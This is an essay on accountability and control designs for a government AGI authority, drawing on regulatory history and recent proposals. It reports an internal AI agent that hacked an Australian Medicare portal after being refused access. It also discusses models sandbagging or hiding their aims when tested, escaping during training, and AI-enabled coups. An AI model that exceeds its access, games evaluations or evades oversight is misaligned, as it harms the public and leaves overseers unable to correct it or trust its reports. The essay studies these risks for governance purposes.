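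A larger penalty could in principle solve this. Friedman (1981) quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's rule that the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the chance that the penalty is imposed. For the AGI authority, that is £600 billion divided by 0.6, or £1 trillion. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) studies how to set officials' pay to deter them from taking bribes. Higher pay makes dismissal a larger penalty, but no salary comes close to £1 trillion.

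*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, shows that a low chance of punishment affects behaviour differently from a capped penalty. Both problems could arise in an AGI authority. Secrecy would make it harder to trace a disaster to a bad decision, and a disaster that brought down the government might reduce the chance of punishment to zero.

Officials care about more than their careers. The head of an AGI authority would presumably be horrified by a catastrophe and might suffer from it herself. But she would have those reasons to be careful even if no forum existed, and they help little if she believes the model is safe, much as the head of the food agency believed in the shorter visits.

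Shavell's analysis suggests a partial remedy. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care owe nothing, even if an accident happens. This gives them a stronger reason to be careful, so some will take proper care even though they could never pay for the whole loss. A legislature could similarly make skipping a required safety test or failing to file reasons for a decision a ground for dismissal, whether or not any harm follows. If the forum discovered 60% of such breaches, the expected penalty would be £1.2 million, well above the official's £150,000 gain. A for-cause clause would permit the dismissal because she would have neglected her duty. However, the rule would not stop an official who completed every test from making a terrible decision.

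### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, economists writing about the development of wild land, showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) sets out the argument in a two-period model, and it applies equally well to releasing an AI model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 this year. Next year there is a 90% chance that it proves safe and brings another 100, and a 10% chance that it proves dangerous and causes a loss of 500. Nobody can withdraw it once it is out, but a year of testing would show whether it is safe.

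- Releasing it now is worth 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = 50.
- Testing it for a year and releasing it only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.

Releasing the model now looks worthwhile, since 50 is better than nothing, but waiting is better still. Waiting is better whenever the chance of bad news multiplied by the loss that waiting would prevent (here 50) exceeds the benefit given up in the meantime (here 10).

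An official who forgot that she would learn more during the year would value a later release at only 90 − 50 = 40 and release the model immediately. The difference between 90 and 40 is the "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Arrow and Fisher's argument allows some irreversible acts. If the possible loss were 50 instead of 500, waiting would prevent an expected loss of only 5 and give up a benefit of 10, so the official should go ahead. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A waiting period therefore doesn't help if the model sits untested throughout.

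Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill to find out how much there is. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, though not necessarily for developing the whole area at once. Similarly, laboratory tests can reveal some of an AI model's dangers, but others may appear only when thousands of people use it. A limited release to a few thousand users may then be better than either a full release or none.

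### AI decisions that are hard to reverse

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The test that matters for an AGI authority is whether anyone could restore something close to the earlier situation without too great a sacrifice. Three kinds of decision do badly on this test.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. If a company releases them, anyone can download and copy them, run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can correct the model or switch it off for everyone, but after a release it can only ask people to delete their copies.

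A developer that deploys an AI agent to act outside the developer's own network can later stop the agent, but stopping it does not undo what it has already done. If an agent breaks into a hospital's server and strangers copy the patients' records, the hospital can repair the server, but nobody can make the records private again.

A laboratory that hands its AI research to AI systems could in principle take the work back, but its researchers may no longer understand the code well enough to do so. Each new model may also depend on work that an earlier model did, so if the earlier model introduced a flaw, the laboratory might have to discard everything built since. The decision to hand over the research is also easy to miss, because a laboratory can make it one task at a time without anyone asking for approval.

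### How late an account can be

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, also measures AI progress by the length of task that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, if an authority approved a model in January and described the decision in an annual report sixteen months later, the newest models by then could handle tasks sixteen times as long. Legislators could learn something from the report about the authority's judgement, but little about the models it was now judging. The trend may not last, and longer tasks are not always more dangerous, but even at half this speed the report would describe an earlier generation of models.

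A breach in Australia shows how long it can take for anyone outside a company to hear of a problem. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal denied it access to some information. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which dates the breach to 19 June because it uses Australian time.

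| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach internally by the end of this period, after reviewing billions of agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew, but had not told the Australian government | At least 29 days |
| From 10 September | OpenAI's email took this long to lead to a warning to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |

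OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, five months after the breach, because a senator had asked for them.

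A law requiring companies to report a breach as soon as they find it could have cut about four weeks from the twelve that passed before OpenAI's email. It would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when OpenAI may not have known about the breach its own agent had caused. OpenAI began its review only after the Hugging Face attack in July.

The delay did little damage here. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce and that a minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. An account after the fact was enough because the harm was small and officials could fix the weakness. If the agent had copied and published medical records, the same email on the same date would have helped the patients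 little.

### Hearing the reasons first

An account comes before the act if the forum receives the agency's reasons while the agency can still change its decision. In the simplest version, the agency files its reasons and then acts. A waiting period gives the forum time to examine those reasons. Staged approval splits one large decision into several smaller ones, with a new account at each stage. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, the agency can notify a small committee with security clearances.

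Congress combined most of these in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the American nuclear programme. When a peaceful use of atomic energy became practical, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and the President sent the report to Congress. The commission could not license the use until Congress had been in session for 90 more days, not counting long adjournments. Licences ran for a fixed period, and the commission could revoke them at any time.

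The licensing rules did not cover research and development. That made sense for power stations, where the main danger begins when the reactor starts running. It would be a serious gap in an AI law, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. For example, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one OpenAI used internally.

The Act also required the commission to keep a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. It could hire as many experts as it thought necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it averaged about 20 staff at a time when most committees could have only four professional and six clerical employees.

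From 1951, the commission also had to submit certain plans to the committee and wait before acting on them. For example, it could not share restricted atomic data with another country until the committee had had the proposal for 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later applied similar requirements to some decisions about secrecy, long-term electricity contracts and payments to contractors. These provisions gave Congress a legislative veto, but the committee often got what it wanted by threatening to use it.

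The committee learned far more than other legislators did. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but found out how many atomic weapons the military had, and where it kept them, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service attribute much of the committee's influence to its insistence on getting information while decisions were still pending. It could affect a policy before officials had committed themselves to it, which is also when Tetlock's participants thought most carefully about the evidence.

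But the committee's influence changed its role. Craig Hosmer, one of its members, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The committee was badly placed to criticise policies it had helped to make. Its members also shared the commission's enthusiasm for nuclear power, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the industry. Other members of Congress could not easily correct the committee because they did not have its secret information.

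The duty to inform the committee did not always work either. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission under President Eisenhower, withheld information, saying that he was also the President's confidential adviser. He had a bitter fight with the committee and declined another term in 1958. As concern about reactor safety grew, the committee lost support, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

### Notice of covert action

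Covert actions are secret operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. Since 1980, the law has generally required the executive branch to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may tell only the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on each committee, eight people in all, none of whom can veto the operation.

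They can still object, and sometimes that is enough to change a plan. In 2004 the Bush administration reportedly scaled back a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, who led the Democrats in the House, protested. Such successes rarely become public, so it is hard to tell how often they happen.

The failures are better known. In 1984, after the mining of Nicaragua's harbours had begun, the CIA's director told the Senate committee about it in one sentence of a long briefing, and the chairman missed it. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned about them from the press that November. Congress tightened the law in 1991 and required the President to approve each operation in writing. He can still delay telling Congress if he later explains why.

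Even prompt notice is of limited use to someone who cannot assess it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on a secret surveillance programme that the White House had disclosed to only a few members of Congress. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he could not fully evaluate the programme. The administration could say it had informed Congress, although nobody in Congress had been able to check its reasoning.

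The intelligence committees have the same legal right as the old joint committee to be "fully and currently informed". The difference in results suggests that the wording of the duty matters less than the staff, time and power behind it.

### When a prior account becomes control

A forum that is given time to respond before a decision can also influence that decision. Whether the forum controls the agency depends largely on what happens if it does nothing, and on who can stop the agency if it objects.

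| Arrangement | If the forum stays silent | If the forum objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency may act at once | The agency may still act |
| Report and wait | The agency acts when the period ends | The agency may act unless the legislature passes a law |
| Veto | The agency acts when the period ends | The agency must stop |
| Consent | The agency cannot act | The agency cannot act |

The first two arrangements are forms of answerability, and the last two are forms of control. The 1946 Act contained both. The commission could issue a civilian licence if Congress passed no law during the 90 days. But it could make atomic bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, so production would have stopped if he had said nothing.

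When the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983, it left Congress free to use report-and-wait rules. Under such a rule, Congress can pass a statute during the waiting period, but a committee cannot block the decision by itself. The agency remains legally independent, though a committee that can influence its next budget may still get its way by expressing disapproval. The length of the waiting period also matters, because a forum that can repeatedly extend it can effectively veto the decision.

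The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows why Bovens kept accountability separate from earlier involvement in a decision, because a forum that has shaped a decision has a reason to defend it. A legislature could reduce this problem by having one body hear the reasons for a decision beforehand and another investigate if something goes wrong.

### What it costs to wait

Ninety days of congressional session can easily take more than four calendar months. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated, the newest models could handle tasks twice as long as the models under review could by the time the authority was allowed to license them. A company waiting for a licence would lose revenue, its customers would lose the use of the model, and a foreign rival might release something worse in the meantime. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, these are the benefits given up by waiting, and for some models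 they will outweigh the danger.

The delay is easier to justify if the rule applies only to steps that are hard to reverse. An authority that wrongly pauses a model can usually lift the pause next week, so it should be able to order one immediately and explain the decision afterwards. It might have only hours to stop an AI agent attacking a hospital. Permission to release a model's weights can wait until a second team has repeated the tests, and it is better to base the length of the delay on how long that takes than on a round number of days.

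Staged approval saves some of the lost time, because a few customers can use the model while testers watch. The authority can then withdraw the model or extend access. But a trial on the company's own computers cannot show everything that strangers would do with the weights, so the final step of releasing them will still involve a guess.

Filing reasons in advance takes very little time. Before approving a release, the authority could file a dated statement of what the tests found, how likely it thinks serious harm is, and what evidence would change its mind. If the model later causes harm, officials cannot claim they gave a warning when they didn't. The statement can stay secret until it is safe to publish, and it is useful even if nobody reads it before the release.

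Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a useful hearing. Telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak, but Rockefeller's briefing was so restricted that he could not get help to understand it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had only eighteen members but still had its own technical staff. A committee overseeing an AGI authority could be equally small, provided its staff had clearances, access to the test results and enough knowledge to challenge them.

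## Whether answerability would be enough for an AGI authority

A small committee with cleared staff could hear an AGI authority's reasons while there was still time to object. How much that would achieve depends on what the authority does. An evaluator tests models and reports what it finds, a licensor decides whether companies may train or release them, and a state project builds them itself. Five questions help to show how far explanation alone could hold each of them to account:

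1. Does it have a mandate against which somebody can measure its results?
2. Can a forum see the facts?
3. Can the forum understand them?
4. Does the forum hear in time to affect the decision?
5. Can anyone act on the forum's judgement?

For interest rates, the answer to all five questions is more or less yes, which is why explanation can replace much of the control over a central bank.

| | Evaluator | Licensor | State project |
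|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable mandate** | Partly, because another team can repeat its tests | Hardly, because a careless licensor can be lucky for years | For speed, but not for safety |
| **Facts visible** | Yes, to people with clearances | Mostly, though few people complain about a lax approval | Only what the project records and hands over |
| **Facts understandable** | Yes, with technical staff | Yes, with technical staff, for today's models | Perhaps not, if its models can mislead their testers |
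| **Heard in time** | Usually | Only if approvals take effect after a delay | Only if the project has to stop at fixed points |
| **Someone can act** | A licensor, a legislature or the company | Courts and the legislature, until the weights are out | The President, while others may need a new law |

Answerability comes closest to being enough for the evaluator, because its work consists of claims that others can check. If it reports that a model cannot find serious flaws in banking software, and a second team gets the same model to find some, a committee can count that as a mistake. The evaluator also has no power to bind anyone, so a licensor or legislature that distrusts a finding can order another test before relying on it.

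A licensor is much harder to judge by its record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful licensor approves only models with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, while a careless one accepts a chance of 1 in 100, and each approves ten models a year. After ten years, the careful licensor has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.999¹⁰⁰), but the careless one still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). A committee that had seen no disasters in ten years could not be sure which kind it was overseeing.

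Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by setting a limit in advance. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, American reactor designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She wanted similar limits for AI, but acknowledged that there is no well-established method for estimating the risks.

Forecasts of smaller events might be a better substitute for the monthly inflation figure. Before a company trained a model, the licensor could predict how the model would score on particular tests and how often it would try to get round its restrictions. A committee could check these predictions within months. A run of bad predictions would be a reason to distrust the licensor, though good ones would not prove that it had judged the risk of a disaster correctly.

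A state project's one easily measured goal is to build AGI before a rival does. Safety has no comparable measure, so schedule pressure could override it, as it did at NASA. With no regulated company to complain, the project's own staff would be the main independent source of information. A forum that heard only about releases would hear too late. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that before a model's release, a thief could steal its weights, its developers could misuse it, and a powerful enough model might escape from the project's computers during training.

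### Three plans for building AGI

Hastings-Woodhouse asked how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the American government should run one. Her main answer was a board of civilian technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would have to stop at several checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave the model access to more systems or data. At each one, the engineers would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that going further is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

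Hastings-Woodhouse compared two existing bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The department must let the Safety Board in and reply to its recommendations, but may reject them, so the Safety Board provides answerability without control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has control because it can bind the companies it regulates. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the AGI board to have control too, but only to permit or halt work. The government would still decide what to do with the technology, including whether to negotiate with a rival country.

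The plan also requires a lot of reporting. Engineers would report every few months, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying CRITIC, a system for reporting urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A special inspector general would look for weaknesses in the safety work, because ordinary inspectors general and the GAO probably lack the expertise.

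Most of these reports would go to the project's own leaders, auditors and board, who are in the chain of command, so they do not count as answerability here. Congress and the public would get information mainly through inspectors general, whom a President can dismiss. The plan therefore provides stronger control by experts than answerability to outsiders.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes dividing control among governments instead. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project, ban frontier training outside it and hire one or more companies to do the work. Forethought, a research organisation, presented the plan as work in progress and expected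 many of the details to be wrong.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the goals it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, but it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders to pass one.

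Forethought's proposal would restrain the host country with technical controls as well as votes. Leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If it proved technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These controls would work even if a government ignored the treaty, but a government that seized a working data centre might still get the decrypted weights, because a computer normally needs them to run a model.

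The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more commercial arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more corporations would develop AGI within rules set by a government, and people, companies and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares. He did not think this ideal, but considered it more practical than many alternatives. Shareholders would receive accounts, question the directors and vote on replacing them. This would make the companies somewhat answerable to foreigners and give foreigners some control, which a national project would not. But shareholders would vote in proportion to their money, and they would mostly want profit. The model's safety would depend on the government's rules and whoever enforced them.

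None of the three plans relies on explanation alone. Each gives someone the power to stop the project or replace its leaders.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American arrangements of autumn 2026 are much more modest. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

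- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no government auditor or standard testing method. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

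This creates a kind of accountability inside each company, because the internal team has to explain itself to a committee that can demand changes. But the company hires the auditor, and the committee belongs to the company's board. The public has no part in the process, even if both approve a dangerous model.

The Super Intelligence Force is the government's side of the arrangement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

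Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on the risks, including "model control and accountability". The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. After a test model from Anthropic submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

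In November the Justice Department added its own task force, which will work with Clayton against foreign and criminal misuse of AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

The Force is highly controllable. All four leaders hold other posts from which the President can dismiss them, and he can presumably change their instructions whenever he likes. Its report to him does not make it answerable, because he also gives it orders. The Force is very different from Nixon's Plumbers because Congress can call its leaders to testify. The new Democratic majorities may well do so, but the witnesses would be people the President can dismiss.

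The President's control over the Force also gives him little formal control over the companies, since the accord binds none of them. They may still cooperate because they want government contracts or fear regulation, but outsiders can't see what each side asked of the other.

### When the overseers cannot follow the evidence

Defenders of independent agencies could accept all these difficulties and propose better forums as the remedy. They could suggest that the authority have a clear mandate and file its reasons before it acts, that a second team repeat its tests, and that a committee with its own experts question the results. Each of these measures has worked somewhere. Insulation would also make it easier for officials to resist ministers and admit mistakes.

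This argument works well for an evaluator, fairly well for a licensor of today's models, and least well for an operator whose AI systems outmatch its overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse cited evidence that models can detect when someone is testing them. A model that did so might deliberately perform badly ("sandbagging") or hide what it was trying to do. The project's leaders could then give Congress a sincere, detailed but wrong account, and tougher questions would not correct it because the leaders themselves would be mistaken.

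To guard against manipulation, she suggested that the person who carries out requests to halt training avoid all contact with the model while on duty.

Overseers could use AI systems to check the project. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the risk team might use the project's own models to forecast dangers, with the board's approval. That would repeat the mistake of NASA's safety reviews, in which every level relied on the same source. A model that had misled the engineers could also mislead the risk team. A system built by someone else would be safer, but if the project is far ahead of everyone else, that system will be weaker than the one it is checking.

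A forum that cannot follow the evidence may notice that it can't. It should then put the burden of proof on the project and refuse permission until the project can explain itself. Hastings-Woodhouse reached the same conclusion about safety cases. Nobody can yet make a complete one for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that insisted on them would probably have to pause. But a forum that can refuse permission has control. Answerability to a strong forum is therefore enough only while the forum can understand what it is judging, and after that somebody needs the power to refuse permission.

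### Elected control, and the danger of a single controller

Many people would give that power only to elected politicians. An error by a dairy inspectorate harms some of the people who buy dairy products, but AGI could change what work people do, how wars are fought and who holds power in a country. These choices involve values as well as technical judgement. An expert may know how likely a model is to escape, but has no special authority to decide how much risk of escape to accept for a cure for cancer. Tucker's principle that legislatures should keep the major choices about winners and losers and Roberts's theory of accountability through the President both support this view.

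Elections are slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double twelve times between one presidential election and the next, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. Voters could punish a President for a reckless release, but they could not undo it. Only politicians already in office could exercise elected control before a release, and their views on AI may have played no part in their election.

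This position also leaves open which elected politicians should have control. It could be a legislature, whose members have to persuade one another. But in the United States, at-will dismissal gives control to one person, the president, and some researchers regard this as the greater danger.

People who seize power, or try to stay in office illegally, have always needed the obedience of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. A head of government who controlled the most capable systems, and had them trained to be loyal to him personally, might no longer need people to cooperate. The power to dismiss people at will would make this easier, because he could replace anyone in the project who objected to the training.

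Forethought gave a related reason for sharing control between countries. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a single leader chosen at random is more likely to want this than a majority of a group is. If each of nine leaders had a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project, giving control to one of them would carry a 10% risk. Requiring six of the nine to agree would reduce the risk to about 1 in 16,000, assuming their intentions were independent.

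That figure is too reassuring. Leaders influence, threaten and bribe one another, so their intentions are not independent. The figure also applies only to Forethought's major decisions. The United States could outvote the other eight founders combined on everything else, and a long series of ordinary decisions about staff, access and security might give its President most of what he needed.

The best reply to those who fear a single controller is that a project that needs the agreement of nine governments may fall behind a rival that needs only one person's, and that rival could already be a dictatorship. Forethought listed bureaucracy and falling behind competitors among the drawbacks of its own plan. An insulated board is not necessarily the answer either, because it would also concentrate power, in a few experts whom nobody could remove. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged this and wanted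 to limit her board to technical safety, although she accepted that fear of a rival might affect how much risk its members tolerated.

People fear a single controller mainly because of what he would do with the systems. A President who can direct a project's staff might use it to seize power, but one who can only stop the project cannot. Hastings-Woodhouse let the President halt all training unilaterally but required the board's consent to continue. A legislature can accept the case for elected control over stopping and still refuse to let any one person decide to proceed.

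### Between explanation and command

Several designs fall between a purely answerable authority and one that politicians direct.

**Legislative override** leaves decisions with the authority but lets elected representatives reverse them openly. It works best if blocking an action is easier than permitting one. For example, a minister could block a release at once, but would need a vote in parliament to permit one that the authority had refused. An override can't undo an irreversible act, so the authority's decisions need a waiting period before they take effect.

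Requiring several institutions to consent to a dismissal protects officials from any one politician without making them impossible to remove. The head of government, two-thirds of the legislature and a court might all have to agree. Because a bad official could stay for months, the law could let any one of the three suspend her power to approve models while the others considered the case, but not let it appoint a replacement.

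An expiring mandate forces politicians to reconsider an arrangement they designed when they knew less. Forethought's treaty would be interim, and permanent arrangements would replace it by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. If a whole licensing law lapses, companies may be free to release anything. A safer law would keep the ban on unlicensed releases and let only the authority's power to grant licences expire. Companies would then press the legislature to act, but politicians who wanted to block renewal until they won concessions would also have more bargaining power.

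**A power to halt but not to direct** suits cases in which overseers can see that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff stop a training run, which she compared to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. The staff might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision, so a saboteur could misuse the power only briefly.

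The more people who can shut down a project, the more often someone will do it by mistake or for their own advantage. If each of Forethought's nine founders could use a kill switch alone, and each had a 5% chance of misusing it each year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). This risk would be bearable if each shutdown ended automatically after a short time, since most of the harm from a wrongful shutdown is lost time.

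### What Congress can still do

American law now rules out some of these designs. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress probably cannot give for-cause removal protection to members of commissions that use executive power, as an AI licensor almost certainly would. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, but it relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AGI authority would lack.

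| Design | Position in the United States after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| For-cause protection for members of a licensing board | Probably unlawful |
| Dismissal only with the Senate's consent | Unlawful for executive officers since the *Myers* case of 1926 |
| Cancellation of a decision by one chamber or a committee | Unlawful since 1983 |
| Cancellation of a decision by a new statute | Lawful, but the President can veto it |
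| Congress keeps the final decision on the largest releases for itself | Lawful, but slow |
| Expiring mandate | Lawful |
| Senate confirmation, required procedures, quorums and supermajority votes | Apparently still lawful |
| Power to halt but not to direct | Lawful, but the President could probably dismiss the people who hold it |

A quorum rule stops a board from acting unless enough members are present. A supermajority rule means that the President's party, which usually has a bare majority on these boards, needs at least one vote from the other side. The Congressional Research Service warned that both could make an agency slow or unable to act at all. That is a serious drawback for most agencies, but for an AI licensor the effect depends on the licensing rule. A paralyzed board would delay releases if models needed its approval before going on sale, but would let every model through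 if they could be sold unless it objected.

How the law counts votes matters as much. Suppose a board has five seats, three of them for the President's party, and needs four votes to approve the release of a model's weights. The President wants a release that both opposition members reject, so he dismisses them. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the remaining three members cannot approve anything, and he has to persuade the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. If it requires only four-fifths of the members in office, those three can approve the release immediately. A well-drafted supermajority rule could therefore preserve some of the protection that for-cause clauses used to give, as long as the Senate is willing to refuse a compliant nominee. The same law should let one or two members order a short halt, so that vacancies never prevent the board from stopping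 something.

Congress has more freedom with an evaluator that only tests models and reports to Congress, because it does not enforce anything, although the Court did not define the limits of executive power. Congress could place the evaluator in the legislative branch, like the GAO, whose head the President cannot dismiss. The evaluator would then depend on companies or another agency to hand over the models, because a power to compel them might count as executive. Congress could also protect the testers instead of the board. The Court left open whether the President can directly dismiss "inferior officers" whom an agency's leaders appoint, so a chief tester might keep some protection that her superiors have lost.

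A state project is the hardest case, because the board would be restraining the President's own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter* and modelled her board partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members' protection from removal is now in doubt too. Supermajority votes would help only if the project obeyed them. If a President secretly ordered it to continue without the board's approval, the engineers might be the only people who knew. Contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety have some legal protection, but such a danger is hard to prove when nobody fully understands the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.
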